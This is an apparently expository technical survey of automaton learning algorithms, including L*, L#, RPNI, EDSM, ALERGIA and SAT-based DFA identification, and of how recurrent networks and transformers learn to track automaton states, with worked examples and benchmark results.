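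The number of membership queries is now of order kn² + n log m. The proof in the Oxford notes gives the explicit bound (k + 1)n² + n log₂ m, which is about 370 queries for ten states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 100 letters. By the counting bound of the previous section, 5,600 random strings guarantee only 99 per cent accuracy, whereas L* learns an exact copy. This comparison leaves out L*'s equivalence queries, of which there may be ten.

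According to the survey *Model Learning* (2019), the original L* produces fewer false hypotheses than versions with a smaller table and so tends to need fewer equivalence queries, although the upper limit of n is the same. In a worked example in the Oxford notes, the target accepts a string if its number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The binary-search version proposes three automata, and the teacher refutes the first two with the same counterexample, bbb. The original version would have put all the prefixes of bbb into the table at once and found the right automaton on the second attempt.

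### Trees in place of the table

To fill in a table, the learner has to ask about every suffix for every prefix, even where one answer would be enough. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) explains that Kearns and Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree. The inner nodes of the tree hold suffixes and the leaves hold states. To find the state of a new prefix, the learner starts at the root, appends the suffix there to the prefix, asks a membership query and follows the branch for the answer.

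In the running example, the root holds the empty suffix. "Accept" leads to q0, while "reject" leads to a second node with the suffix a, which separates q1 from q2. The prefixes b and aaa now need one query each instead of two, which reduces the run from 11 membership queries to nine. TTT, an algorithm by Isberner and colleagues, refines the tree further by finding and discarding the redundant parts of long counterexamples, which gives it the smallest possible memory use. According to Fernando and colleagues, it is widely considered the state of the art among learners with this kind of teacher.

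*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, which uses neither the table nor the separate discrimination tree. L# learns Mealy machines, so each query returns an output after every letter. It stores all these outputs in one tree with a node for every prefix it has seen. Two nodes are "apart" if the tree already contains a suffix on which they give different outputs, so they must represent different states.

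The basis contains the nodes that L# has identified as different states, and the frontier contains the nodes one letter beyond them. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it is a new state and joins the basis. If it could still match two basis nodes, L# queries it with a suffix that separates them, and the answer must rule out at least one. Once the basis has a transition for every letter and every frontier node has a possible match, L# builds a hypothesis. It checks the hypothesis against the whole tree before submitting it to the teacher, so it never needs the same counterexample twice.

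Suppose the machine in the running example answers an output query with its verdict after every letter. The trace aaaaa then produces reject, reject, accept, reject, reject. This proves that the start and the states after a and aa all differ, because the next two a's produce reject–reject from the first, reject–accept from the second and accept–reject from the third. If we also know that the machine has only three states, the state after aaa must be the start again. Three more traces, baa, abaa and aabaa, settle the remaining transitions, so four traces determine the machine. They contain 14 distinct labelled prefixes, so the same evidence counts as four output queries or 14 membership queries.

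In the worst case, L# needs on the order of kn² + n log m queries, the same as TTT and the method of Rivest and Schapire. It needed far fewer when Vaandrager and colleagues tested it on models of bank cards and of the SSH, TCP and TLS network protocols, the largest with 66 states and 13 inputs. L# used between kn and 4kn output queries, which for a machine of that largest size is 858 to 3,432, while kn² is about 57,000. The prototype easily learned machines with hundreds of states but failed on one with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

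### When nobody can answer the equivalence query

Experimenters can answer membership queries about any system they can run on chosen inputs, such as a network protocol, a parser or a trained neural network, but they usually have to replace equivalence queries with tests. In her 1988 study of query types, Angluin suggested drawing the test strings at random from some distribution. The learner compares the hypothesis with the target on each string and uses the first one on which they disagree as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner returns the hypothesis.

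With ε again as the tolerated error rate and δ as the risk of exceeding it, the i-th hypothesis has to pass

q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

tests, rounded up. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings passes them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^(q_i), which is at most δ/2^i. These risks add up to at most δ over all the hypotheses, however many there are. The term i ln 2 is thus the price of testing repeatedly, since every new hypothesis is another chance to be fooled.

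With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner in the running example tests the first hypothesis on up to 369 strings and the second on up to 439, for a total of up to 808 test strings in addition to the 14 membership queries. The total is usually lower. About a third of random 20-letter strings have a number of a's divisible by 3, and nearly all of these refute the first hypothesis, so it should fail after about three tests. The second hypothesis is correct but still has to pass all 439 tests, because the learner stops only when a hypothesis has passed every test. Random counterexamples also tend to be longer than aaa, which makes the binary search of Rivest and Schapire more useful.

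For a ten-state target, the ten possible rounds of testing use about 6,800 strings in the worst case, while 5,600 random strings are enough for a learner that returns any consistent ten-state DFA. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't show that L* needs more data. They do suggest that, when the test strings are counted and 99 per cent accuracy is enough, the guaranteed advantage of L* is mainly computational. L* builds its automaton in polynomial time, while finding a smallest consistent DFA for a fixed set of random strings is NP-complete.

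A better way of choosing membership queries saves little if most of the effort goes into testing hypotheses, and measurements also suggest that it does. Vaandrager and colleagues ran each learning task 100 times, with a random testing tool in place of the equivalence query, and counted the input symbols sent to the system. In the learning phase alone, the algorithms differed visibly. L* with Rivest and Schapire's improvement was the worst, and a version of L# that adapts each input to the outputs so far was always among the best. When they added the symbols sent during testing, all the algorithms came out very close, which they attributed to testing dominating the process. However, their plots use a logarithmic scale, on which moderate differences look small. They also cite a study by Aslam and colleagues of 202 industrial software components at ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines.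 Learning succeeded within the time limit for 134 of them, and the main bottleneck was testing the hypotheses.

### The combination lock

Random testing also gives a weaker guarantee than a real equivalence query, because the guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the test strings are drawn. The standard example of what it can miss is a combination lock, an automaton that accepts a single string of N letters over a two-letter alphabet. The 20-state machine for an 18-letter string in the previous section is a combination lock.

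Angluin shows that a learner using only membership queries may need 2^N − 1 of them to identify the string, or 262,143 for N = 18. This happens when the teacher has not chosen the string in advance and answers "no" for as long as it can, because each "no" eliminates only one of the 2^N candidates. Equivalence queries that return only yes or no do not help, because each wrong guess also eliminates at most one candidate.

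If the learner can also ask for counterexamples, it can propose the automaton that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the combination. By the bound in the Oxford notes, L* then needs at most about 1,300 membership queries to work out the other states, provided that no later counterexample is longer than 32 letters. This works only because the learner may propose an automaton that is not a lock. Angluin notes that if every proposal must accept exactly one string, the teacher can return that string as the counterexample, and the learner again needs 2^N − 1 queries.

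With random testing, the learner will almost certainly stop with the automaton that rejects everything, because the 369 strings that test the first hypothesis have only about a 0.14 per cent chance of including the combination.

No finite set of tests solves the problem, since some lock always has a combination outside the set. Knowing the target's size can help. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) recounts that Moore first proved membership queries insufficient, and that Angluin later gave an algorithm that succeeds with them alone if it is given the number of states. In the worst case the algorithm needs exponentially many queries, which the lock example shows is unavoidable.

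### Other kinds of answers

In the prefix query of Fernando and colleagues, the teacher says whether a string is in the language, could still become a member if more letters followed (a live prefix), or cannot become one whatever follows (a dead prefix). Many parsers already provide this information, because they report an error as soon as no continuation could make the input valid. For a combination lock of known length, the learner can then find the combination one letter at a time, as if the lock clicked at each correct digit. If 0 is a live prefix, the first letter is 0, and if it is dead, the first letter is 1. For N = 18, this takes 18 queries instead of up to 262,143.

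PL*, a variant of L* by Fernando and colleagues, uses dead prefixes to fill in parts of the table without queries, since every extension of a dead prefix is also outside the language. They prove that PL* makes fewer queries than L* whenever the language has dead prefixes, which they say is true of most languages of practical interest. The running example has none, because adding one or two a's to any string it rejects produces a string it accepts. PL* therefore cannot save queries on it this way.

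A correction query would help even there. For a live prefix, the teacher also returns a shortest string that completes it. In the example, the correction for a is aa and the correction for aa is a, so each answer identifies the state. Seven such queries and one equivalence query are enough. LCA, an algorithm by Becerra-Bonache and colleagues, works this way, but Fernando and colleagues object that no practical system, not even a parser, seems able to supply the corrections.

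Answers can also be less informative than in L*. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) deals with a teacher that may leave some strings undecided. The learner looks for the smallest automaton that gets the decided strings right, and equivalence queries are replaced by validity queries, which check a proposed automaton against only those strings. On 1,900 benchmarks built from random DFAs with 4 to 23 states, the new algorithm solved 1,805 within 200 seconds each, while an earlier method based on L* solved 1,073. It also asked far fewer membership and validity queries, but on most benchmarks it spent over 95 per cent of its running time in a constraint solver. Because some answers are missing, the learner can't compare rows cell by cell. It has to search for a grouping of prefixes that the known labels allow, as does every learner that works from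 a fixed set of labelled strings.

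## RPNI: learning an automaton by merging states

RPNI searches for such a grouping greedily. It begins with a tree in which every prefix has its own state, merges states pair by pair, and never undoes a merge. Oncina and García (1992), in *Inferring regular languages in polynomial update time*, proved that this procedure returns the correct automaton whenever the data includes certain strings.

### The merging procedure

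Each state in this prefix tree takes the label, accept or reject, of the string that leads to it, or is unlabelled if that string is not in the data. The tree only memorises the data, and merging states makes it generalise. Merging two states on the same path turns the part of the path between them into a loop, so the automaton can read infinitely many strings.

*Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages* (Soubki and Heinz, 2023) explains the search with colours. Red states will appear in the final automaton, and blue states are the candidates one letter beyond them, much like the basis and the frontier in L#. At the start only the root is red. RPNI takes the blue states in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, and tries to merge each one with the red states in the same order. It keeps the first merge that fits the data. If no merge fits, the blue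 state turns red and its children become blue. The search ends when no blue states are left.

To merge a blue state with a red one, RPNI redirects the transition that leads to the blue state so that it leads to the red one. If the merged state has two transitions on the same letter, which a DFA does not allow, RPNI merges their targets too, and repeats this process, called folding, until every state has at most one transition per letter. If folding joins an accepting state to a rejecting one, RPNI undoes the whole merge. In the simplest case, the conflict comes from two training strings xz and yz with different labels, so z is a distinguishing suffix for the prefixes x and y.

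### A full run on ten strings

The target is again the divisible-by-3 automaton. The training data are five accepted strings (the empty string, b, aaa, abaa and aaba) and five rejected ones (a, aa, ab, aab and aba). Every prefix of these strings is one of the ten, so the tree has ten states, and each is labelled as accepting or rejecting.

| Blue state | Red state tried | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
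| a | empty string | a rejects, the start accepts | clash, so a turns red |
| b | empty string | both accept | merge |
| aa | empty string | aa rejects, the start accepts | clash |
| aa | a | folding adds aaa, which accepts | clash, so aa turns red |
| ab | empty string | ab rejects, the start accepts | clash |
| ab | a | folding joins aba to aa and abaa to aaa, and all labels agree | merge |
| aaa | empty string | both accept | merge |
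| aab | empty string | aab rejects, the start accepts | clash |
| aab | a | folding joins aaba, which accepts, to aa, which rejects | clash |
| aab | aa | folding joins aaba to the start, and all labels agree | merge |

The three red states are the empty string, a and aa, which correspond to q0, q1 and q2. Two of the six transitions come directly from the tree, and the other four come from the successful merges. The result is the correct automaton, in which the letter b leads from each state back to itself and the third a leads back to the start.

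### The same run without two of the strings

Suppose aaa and aaba are missing from the data. The run starts as before, but when RPNI tries to merge aa with a, folding joins only aab to ab, and both reject. Nothing contradicts the merge, so RPNI keeps it. Either missing string would have prevented the merge.

The mistake has consequences later in the run. The automaton now stays in state a however many further a's it reads, but it still has to accept abaa. RPNI can no longer merge ab with a, because folding would then join abaa, which accepts, to a, which rejects. It has to keep ab and aba as separate states:

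| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | start | accept |
| a | a | ab | reject |
| ab | aba | none | reject |
| aba | start | none | reject |

This automaton classifies all eight training strings correctly, but it rejects aaa. It also rejects aaba and any string for which it lacks a transition. With less data, RPNI has returned a larger automaton, even though the three-state target fits the same eight strings. A wrong merge can create conflicts that block correct merges later, so it can make the result too large instead of too simple.

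With so little data, the details of the implementation matter. *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (Parekh and Honavar, 2001) describes a version that builds the tree from only the accepted strings and checks the rejected ones after each merge. For these eight strings, that tree has no state for aa, so the algorithm never considers the wrong merge. The resulting automaton accepts aaa but rejects aaba, because it has no transition for b after two a's.

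### The characteristic sample

Oncina and García's guarantee specifies which strings the data has to contain. As Parekh and Honavar present it, the definition starts from two sets of prefixes. The short prefixes are the first strings, in order of length and then alphabetically, that lead to each state from which the automaton can still reach acceptance. The kernel consists of the empty string and all one-letter extensions of short prefixes, again leaving out those from which acceptance is impossible. A set of labelled strings is characteristic if it meets two conditions:

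1. For every string u in the kernel, the accepted examples include u itself if u belongs to the language, and otherwise some continuation of u.
2. For every short prefix s and every kernel string u that lead to different states, there is a suffix z such that the data contains both sz and uz, one of them accepted and the other rejected.

The first condition ensures that every useful transition appears in the tree. The second ensures that every merge RPNI should reject causes a clash.

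In the running example, the short prefixes are the empty string, a and aa. The kernel adds their extensions, which makes seven strings: the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, aaa and aab. The sample uses the first suffix that meets each requirement. The labels of the seven kernel strings separate q0 from the other two states. Separating q1 from q2 takes the suffix a, which adds aba and aaba. Finally, ab needs an accepted continuation, and the first is abaa, which completes the ten strings of the full run.

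The proof that such a sample is sufficient is by induction on RPNI's decisions. Suppose that all decisions so far have been correct. If the next blue state and a red state represent the same state of the target, merging them cannot cause a clash, because the target accepts the same continuations from both. If they represent different states, the second condition guarantees a clash. The next decision is therefore also correct. The proof relies on the fixed order of merges, which ensures that the red states are always short prefixes, and these depend only on the target. The sample remains sufficient if more correctly labelled strings are added.

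Parekh and Honavar show that, for n states and k letters, the sample needs at most n²(k + 1) + nk accepted strings and n²(k + 1) − n rejected ones, each with at most 2n − 1 letters. For ten states and two letters, that is 610 strings of up to 19 letters. For the running example, the bound is 57 strings, but ten are enough. RPNI's running time is also polynomial, growing at most with the cube of the total length of the data. Some kinds of language description do not have small characteristic samples. *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* (de la Higuera, 1997) proved that no learner can identify nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states for the same letter, from polynomial time and data in this sense.

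### Why more data may not help

The guarantee depends on which strings the data contains, and no number of other strings can replace them. For example, there are 171,801 strings of up to 100 letters that contain at most two a's. Given all of them with their labels, RPNI returns a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings without any a's. This automaton agrees with every label but wrongly rejects aaa.

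Soubki and Heinz observed a similar effect on MLRegTest, a benchmark of regular languages in which the shortest training string has 20 letters. They used 1,140 of its languages, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected test strings, so guessing gives 50 per cent. RPNI averaged 58.9 per cent accuracy with 1,000 training strings and 65.0 per cent with 100,000, below the neural networks tested on the same data. They then added up to 950 strings of 1 to 19 letters. This raised accuracy with the smallest training sets, which still had fewer than 2,000 strings, to 74.4 per cent, higher than with the original 100,000.

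They conclude that the original data lacked characteristic samples. The enlarged sets probably still lacked them for many languages, since even the largest gave only 79.6 per cent. The automata RPNI learned from the original data had on average 92 times as many states as the targets, with a median ratio of 13, which also suggests wrong merges like the one above.

Constructing a characteristic sample requires knowing the target, so the guarantee is most useful when the data source tends to provide informative strings. Parekh and Honavar analyse a source that is more likely to produce strings that a short program can compute from a description of the target. Characteristic strings qualify, because a program can list them all and select one by its position in the list. A polynomial number of random draws therefore contains the whole sample with high probability, and RPNI identifies the target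 exactly. Parekh and Honavar acknowledge that such a source makes collusion possible, since it could encode the entire automaton in a single example.

### EDSM and the Abbadingo competition

When the data is too sparse to contain a characteristic sample, the order of merges matters. RPNI orders merges without regard to how much evidence supports them. In the full run, its first merge, of b with the start state, is based on a single comparison of labels, while the later merge of ab with a is based on three.

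Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) performs the best-supported merge first. Rodney Price devised it for Abbadingo One, a 1997 competition described in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998). To score a merge, the algorithm finds the groups of states that folding would combine. It rejects the merge if any group contains conflicting labels. Otherwise, each group adds one point to the score for every label after its first, because the first label determines whether the group accepts or rejects and only the others test it.

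On the ten strings, EDSM would merge ab with a before merging b with the start. On the eight strings, the wrong merge of aa with a and the correct merge of ab with a both score two points, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. If it merges ab with a first, abaa becomes evidence against the wrong merge, and the final automaton accepts aaa.

The competition's targets were random automata over two letters, with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states. The training strings were random too, and for the smallest targets had at most 15 letters. A contestant solved a problem by labelling at least 99 per cent of 1,800 new strings correctly. To prevent contestants from tuning their programs on the test set, the organisers' server reported only whether a submission had reached that threshold. Contestants solved nine of the twelve problems:

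| States in target | Training strings, densest data | Training strings, medium | Training strings, sparsest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478 (solved) | 2,499 (solved) | 1,521 (solved) |
| 128 | 10,723 (solved) | 7,553 (solved) | 4,382 (unsolved) |
| 256 | 28,413 (solved) | 19,834 (solved) | 11,255 (unsolved) |
| 512 | 87,500 (solved) | 60,000 (solved) | 32,500 (unsolved) |

Hugues Juillé solved the first four problems with a search that explored many sequences of merges in parallel, but this required too much computation for larger targets. EDSM then solved the remaining problems in the first two columns. Juillé solved the smallest problem in the last column by adding a search over EDSM's first few decisions.

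These results required far less data than the counting bound suggests. For 64 states, with duplicates removed, the bound requires about 37,900 random strings to guarantee 99 per cent accuracy. It holds even for the worst target and distribution, whereas the competition drew its targets and strings at random.

Price's reasoning explains where EDSM stops working. If each comparison of labels has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, a wrong merge survives ten comparisons less than once in a thousand times. Building a 64-state automaton over two letters takes at most 65 merges, so if each has passed ten comparisons, the probability that all of them are correct is about 93 per cent. In the 64-state problems, the best first merges had scores of 19, 13 and 5, from the densest data to the sparsest. EDSM solved problems like the first two by itself but not the third.

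The error falls abruptly as the number of training strings grows. Lang and colleagues ran an early version of EDSM on 100 new problems of each size, and for 64 states the median error was about 48 per cent with 1,521 strings and 0.4 per cent with 2,499. Between these points, with 2,000 strings, their improved version reached 99 per cent accuracy on 379 of 1,000 problems, while an older algorithm with a fixed merging order did so on 26.

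The improved version considers merging any two states. A faster version, which uses red and blue states, reached the threshold on 311 problems. It first turns blue states red if they cannot be merged with any red state, and merges states only when no such blue states remain. Reversing this order raised the median error on problems with 2,500 strings from 0.4 to 39 per cent, because the program then made merges before better-supported ones became available.

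### ALERGIA: merging by frequencies

ALERGIA, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, needs no rejected strings. It learns a probabilistic automaton, which assigns each string a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. Its prefix tree records how many training strings reach each state, end there and continue with each letter. ALERGIA merges two states if the relative frequencies of ending and of continuing with each letter do not differ significantly between them.

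Suppose that n₁ strings reach one state and n₂ reach the other, and that f₁ and f₂ of them continue with the letter a. The Hoeffding test, named after a bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability, treats the states as compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where a smaller α demands stronger evidence of a difference. ALERGIA applies the same test to the other letters, to the frequency of ending, and to the states that the same letters lead to. With α = 0.05 and 100 strings through each state, it overlooks differences of up to 27 percentage points. With 10,000 strings through each, the limit falls to 2.7 points.

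Suppose a source produces only strings that the running example accepts, choosing a and b equally often and sometimes stopping when the machine is in q0. No string ends in q1 or q2, and the next letters are equally frequent in both, so the first comparison shows no difference. But after one more a, strings that were in q2 sometimes end, while strings that were in q1 never do. The suffix a again separates the two states, but ALERGIA needs enough strings for the difference to be significant.

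This makes ALERGIA suitable for software logs, which record what a program did but not what it could never do. *FlexFringe* (2022) notes that the statistical tests find the states and transitions, so labels are needed only to give the states a meaning. ALERGIA's accuracy depends more on the amount of training data than RPNI's does. Soubki and Heinz used ALERGIA as a classifier by training one automaton on the accepted strings and another on the rejected strings, then classifying each test string according to which automaton gave it the higher probability. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 strings raised average accuracy from 56.0 to 66.0 per cent, while adding the short strings to the smallest sets raised it only to 57.8 per cent.

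### Searching for the smallest automaton

RPNI, EDSM and ALERGIA never undo a merge. An exact learner instead searches for the smallest DFA that fits the data. This problem is NP-complete, but SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logical formulas, can often handle cases of moderate size.

*Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) explains the standard method, which Heule and Verwer introduced. The method fixes the number of DFA states, C, and represents each as a colour to assign to states of the prefix tree. The formula requires that every tree state has a colour, that accepting and rejecting states never share one, and that if two states share a colour, so do their children on the same letter. A solution is a DFA with C states. If none exists, the program increases C by one and tries again. C starts at the size of a set of tree states in which no two can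 merge, since each needs its own colour.

The empty string, a and aba form such a set for the eight strings on which RPNI went wrong, so the search starts at C = 3 and succeeds immediately. Only two three-state automata fit the data, and they differ only in where b leads from q2. Both accept aaa, so the exact learner avoids RPNI's mistake, but the data do not determine which of the two is the target.

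The cost is computing time. The number of clauses in the formula grows with C² times the size of the tree. Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), in *DFAMiner*, shrink the tree before the solver starts by joining states whose subtrees are identical, including which strings have no label. In one set of data with a very regular structure, this reduced 20.7 million states to 2,533. On random strings the reduction was about threefold, and so was the gain in speed. The researchers tested 100 problems of each size, with a two-letter alphabet and 50 random strings per state, and allowed 20 minutes for each problem:

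| States in target | Training strings | Solved by DFA-Inductor, an earlier tool | Solved by DFAMiner's faster variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 600 | 96% | 100% |
| 13 | 650 | 74% | 99% |
| 14 | 700 | 19% | 76% |
| 15 | 750 | 6% | 37% |
| 16 | 800 | 1% | 4% |

Solving a problem here means finding a smallest consistent DFA, which may not be the target. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) reduces the problem size in a different way, by looking for several DFAs that together accept all the positive examples, with at least one of them rejecting each negative example.

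An exact solver is therefore the strongest choice for a target of a dozen states when the data is sparse, but merging is still the practical method for targets with hundreds of states. Some programs combine the two. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) reports that Heule and Verwer first reduced the tree with greedy merges and gave only the remainder to the solver, because their formulas could exceed 100 million clauses on very large problems. FlexFringe, a widely used merging program, grew out of that work.

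Other algorithms improve on how RPNI chooses merges. EDSM had the best overall results of the three merging algorithms that Soubki and Heinz compared, though RPNI was close behind. *Learning DFAs by Evolving Short Sequences of Merges* (Guillaumier and Abela, 2021) uses an evolutionary search to choose the first merges, preferring those that lead to small automata, and EDSM to choose the rest. On random targets with sparse data, this method was considerably more likely than EDSM alone to find the exact target or an automaton with low error.

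## How neural sequence models learn to track a state

State-merging programs start with explicit states and only have to decide which of them are the same. A neural network starts with random weights, so to imitate an automaton on strings of any length, it has to learn both an internal representation of the current state and a reliable way to update it.

### One update or many layers

A recurrent network applies the same update after every letter. In the running example, this update has to handle only six cases, one for each pair of state and letter. Once it handles them reliably, it works as well at the five-hundredth letter as at the fifth. Training is difficult because it has to simultaneously find the vectors that represent the states and the update that connects them.

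A transformer passes all positions through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why this makes it difficult to update a state step by step. If each new state depends on the previous one, the new state has to be at least one layer higher, so a six-layer transformer runs out of layers after about six letters.

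A transformer can track the state over longer inputs by combining letters in groups. In the running example, the letter a adds 1 to the remainder and b adds nothing. One layer can work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring letters, the next layer the effect of each group of four, and so on, so five layers cover 32 letters. The same method works for any DFA, because the effect of a group of letters is always a table that gives the resulting state for each starting state. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives such a construction for every DFA and every maximum input length, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of that length.

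A transformer of fixed depth cannot track the state of some automata over arbitrarily long sequences, unless two complexity classes turn out to be equal. Merrill and colleagues showed this in 2024 for the task of tracking the order of five objects as they are repeatedly rearranged, a result cited in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist but, as Mozer and colleagues note, not that training can find them. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to decide whether strings belong to each of 18 formal languages. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its hidden vector keeps. The recurrent networks often did better than the transformer,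 which generalised perfectly to longer strings on fewer of the languages.

### The smallest sufficient training set

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data different kinds of network need to learn to add a list of integers from 0 to m − 1 modulo m. An automaton with m states can do this task, which for m = 2 is computing the parity of the bits. The researchers varied m from 2 to 100 and the maximum list length from 5 to 30, and carried out more than 200,000 training runs. They compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent models: an LSTM and a "dense" state-space model, which multiplies its state by a different matrix for each input integer.

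They also varied the labels. For the input 2 1 0 3 4 and m = 5, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, and the model has to produce one of the following:

- Final answer only: the model reads the whole input and outputs 0.
- Chain of thought: the model reads the whole input and then writes out 2 3 3 1 0.
- Aligned chain of thought: the model outputs each running sum as soon as it has read the corresponding number.

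For each setting, the researchers used binary search to look for the smallest sufficient training set. A size counted as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeded, so a typical run may need more data.

For parity with only the final answer as a label, and with lengths mixed evenly from 2 up to the maximum, the search gave these sizes:

| Maximum length | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
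|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 549 | 21 | 27 |
| 20 | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| 30 | not learned | 54 | 70 |

The transformer needed more than half of the 60 bit strings with two to five letters. At a maximum length of 10, it needed over a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings, while the LSTM needed about 1 per cent. At a maximum length of 20, the transformer failed even when the training set contained nearly all of the 2.1 million possible strings, so a lack of data cannot explain the failure. Longer training might have succeeded, since each run processed at most 16 million strings, or fewer than eight passes through such a set. The LSTM's slight improvement from 64 to 54 examples is probably noise, since a smaller LSTM needed 67 and 109 at the same two lengths.

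Recurrent networks also have limits when they see only final answers. With m = 5, the LSTM needed 707 examples at a maximum length of 10 and failed at 20. Labels for the running sums make this task learnable for both architectures, but the best format for one is the worst for the other:

| Labels (m = 5, lengths up to 20) | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | not learned |
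| Chain of thought | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Aligned chain of thought | 2,000,000 | 80 |

Both chain-of-thought formats contain the same running sums, but the transformer needs over a thousand times more data in the aligned format, where it has to give each sum immediately after the corresponding input. In the ordinary format, it can read the sums it has already written, so each new one takes a single addition. The evaluation also made this easier by supplying the correct earlier sums instead of the model's own. In the aligned format, the transformer has to compute every sum from the inputs in one pass through its layers. The ordinary format is harder for the LSTM because it has to remember the whole input before it writes the first sum, whereas aligned labels give it the correct state after every update.

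Whether the LSTM or the transformer is more sample-efficient depends on the label format. The LSTM needs 25,000 times less data than the transformer with aligned labels, but 40 times more with ordinary chain of thought. If each model is trained with the format that suits it, the LSTM needs about a twentieth of the transformer's data.

The aligned task would be very easy for a symbolic learner, because each label identifies the current state. A program that recorded the transitions would have to see all 25 pairs of state and input number, which takes about 95 random steps on average. In its best run, the dense state-space model needed only slightly more: ten sequences with an average of 11 numbers each, or about 110 steps. The LSTM used about 880 steps and the transformer more than 20 million.

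In the aligned format, longer sequences contain more labels, which helps the recurrent models. With m = 5, the LSTM needed 153 sequences when the maximum length was 5, but only 47 when it was 30. When only the final answer is labelled, short strings are more useful. When the researchers filled the training set with the shortest strings first, the LSTM learned parity up to length 30 from 16 examples, none longer than four letters.

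### Whether different lengths share a solution

If a model has learned one update that works at every step, examples of one length should also help with other lengths. To test this, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a single model that handles all lengths from 2 to L with a separate model for each length. The sharing factor is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where N_n is the smallest sufficient training set for length n alone and N_joint is the smallest for all the lengths together. A value above 1 means that the lengths help one another. A value near 1 suggests that the model learns each length separately, and a value below 1 that training on several lengths makes the task harder.

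For the transformer with ordinary chain of thought, m = 5 and lengths up to 10, the factor was 0.28. The transformer needs about 30 examples for a single length (33 at length 5 and 30 at length 10), so nine separate models need roughly 300 in total, while one model for all nine lengths needs about 1,100. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the solutions for different lengths compete for the model's capacity. Input positions may also contribute, because the distance back to the next number the model has to add is constant when all strings have the same length but varies when their lengths differ.

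The transformer's factor was also at most about 1 with final answers and with aligned labels. Mamba, a widely used state-space model, did slightly better in these two formats but remained far below the two recurrent models, whose factors were well above 1. The recurrent models' factors fell to about 1 only in the ordinary chain-of-thought format, where memory is the bottleneck. The pattern was the same when the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the rearrangements affects the result.

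The factor was also associated with success on longer strings. The researchers tested each model on sequences twice as long as any in its training data and scored it on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The transformer never scored above 0.04. The LSTM scored 1.00 for every m up to 20 with aligned labels and evenly mixed lengths.

The architectures in these comparisons differ in many ways, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of recurrence. Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating it by adding recurrence to a transformer. At each letter, their model combines the output of its lower layers with the final output for the previous letter and passes the result to its upper layers. They trained five versions, each with a different split of eight layers into lower and upper, on parity with at most 40 bits. Two versions classified 256-bit strings with 100 per cent accuracy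 in all three runs, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer stayed at chance. Without the feedback, every version also fell to chance on longer strings.

How often the feedback must be updated depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues updated it only once every four letters, accuracy on 64-bit parity was still 99 per cent, but on sequences of 64 swaps of five objects it fell from 100 to 20 per cent. Feedback also slows training, because the model has to process the letters in order. In one timing test, training steps were more than four times as fast without feedback.

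### Why small errors grow

Even a network that has learned the right update may not apply it exactly. A DFA is always in one of its states, but a network's hidden vector can end up slightly off the point that represents the state. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows that whether such errors disappear or accumulate depends on the form of the update.

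Their main theorem concerns affine updates, which replace the hidden vector h with Ah + b, where A and b may depend on the input letter but not on h. Most state-space models use such updates. Some input sequences, such as aaa in the running example, should leave every state unchanged. The combined update for such a sequence is also affine, so it has the form Ah + b with its own A and b. If it maps the vectors c and c′ of two different states exactly to themselves, then Ac + b = c and Ac′ + b = c′, and subtracting gives A(c − c′) = c − c′. An error in the direction from one state to the other is therefore the same size after the sequence as before it.

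In the simplest case, a network stores two states as the numbers 0 and 1. An affine function that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 must leave every number unchanged, so a state that has drifted to 0.1 stays there. An S-shaped function can keep 0 and 1 fixed while pulling 0.1 towards 0 and 0.9 towards 1. A recurrent network with a nonlinear function such as tanh in its update can therefore correct small errors, although training is not guaranteed to make it do so.

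A trained affine network also adds a small error in each cycle, and these errors persist. If they tend to point in the same direction, their sum grows in proportion to the number of cycles. With states one unit apart and an error of 0.001 per cycle, the hidden vector would be halfway to the wrong state after 500 cycles. The drift would be barely noticeable over the few dozen letters of a typical training string.

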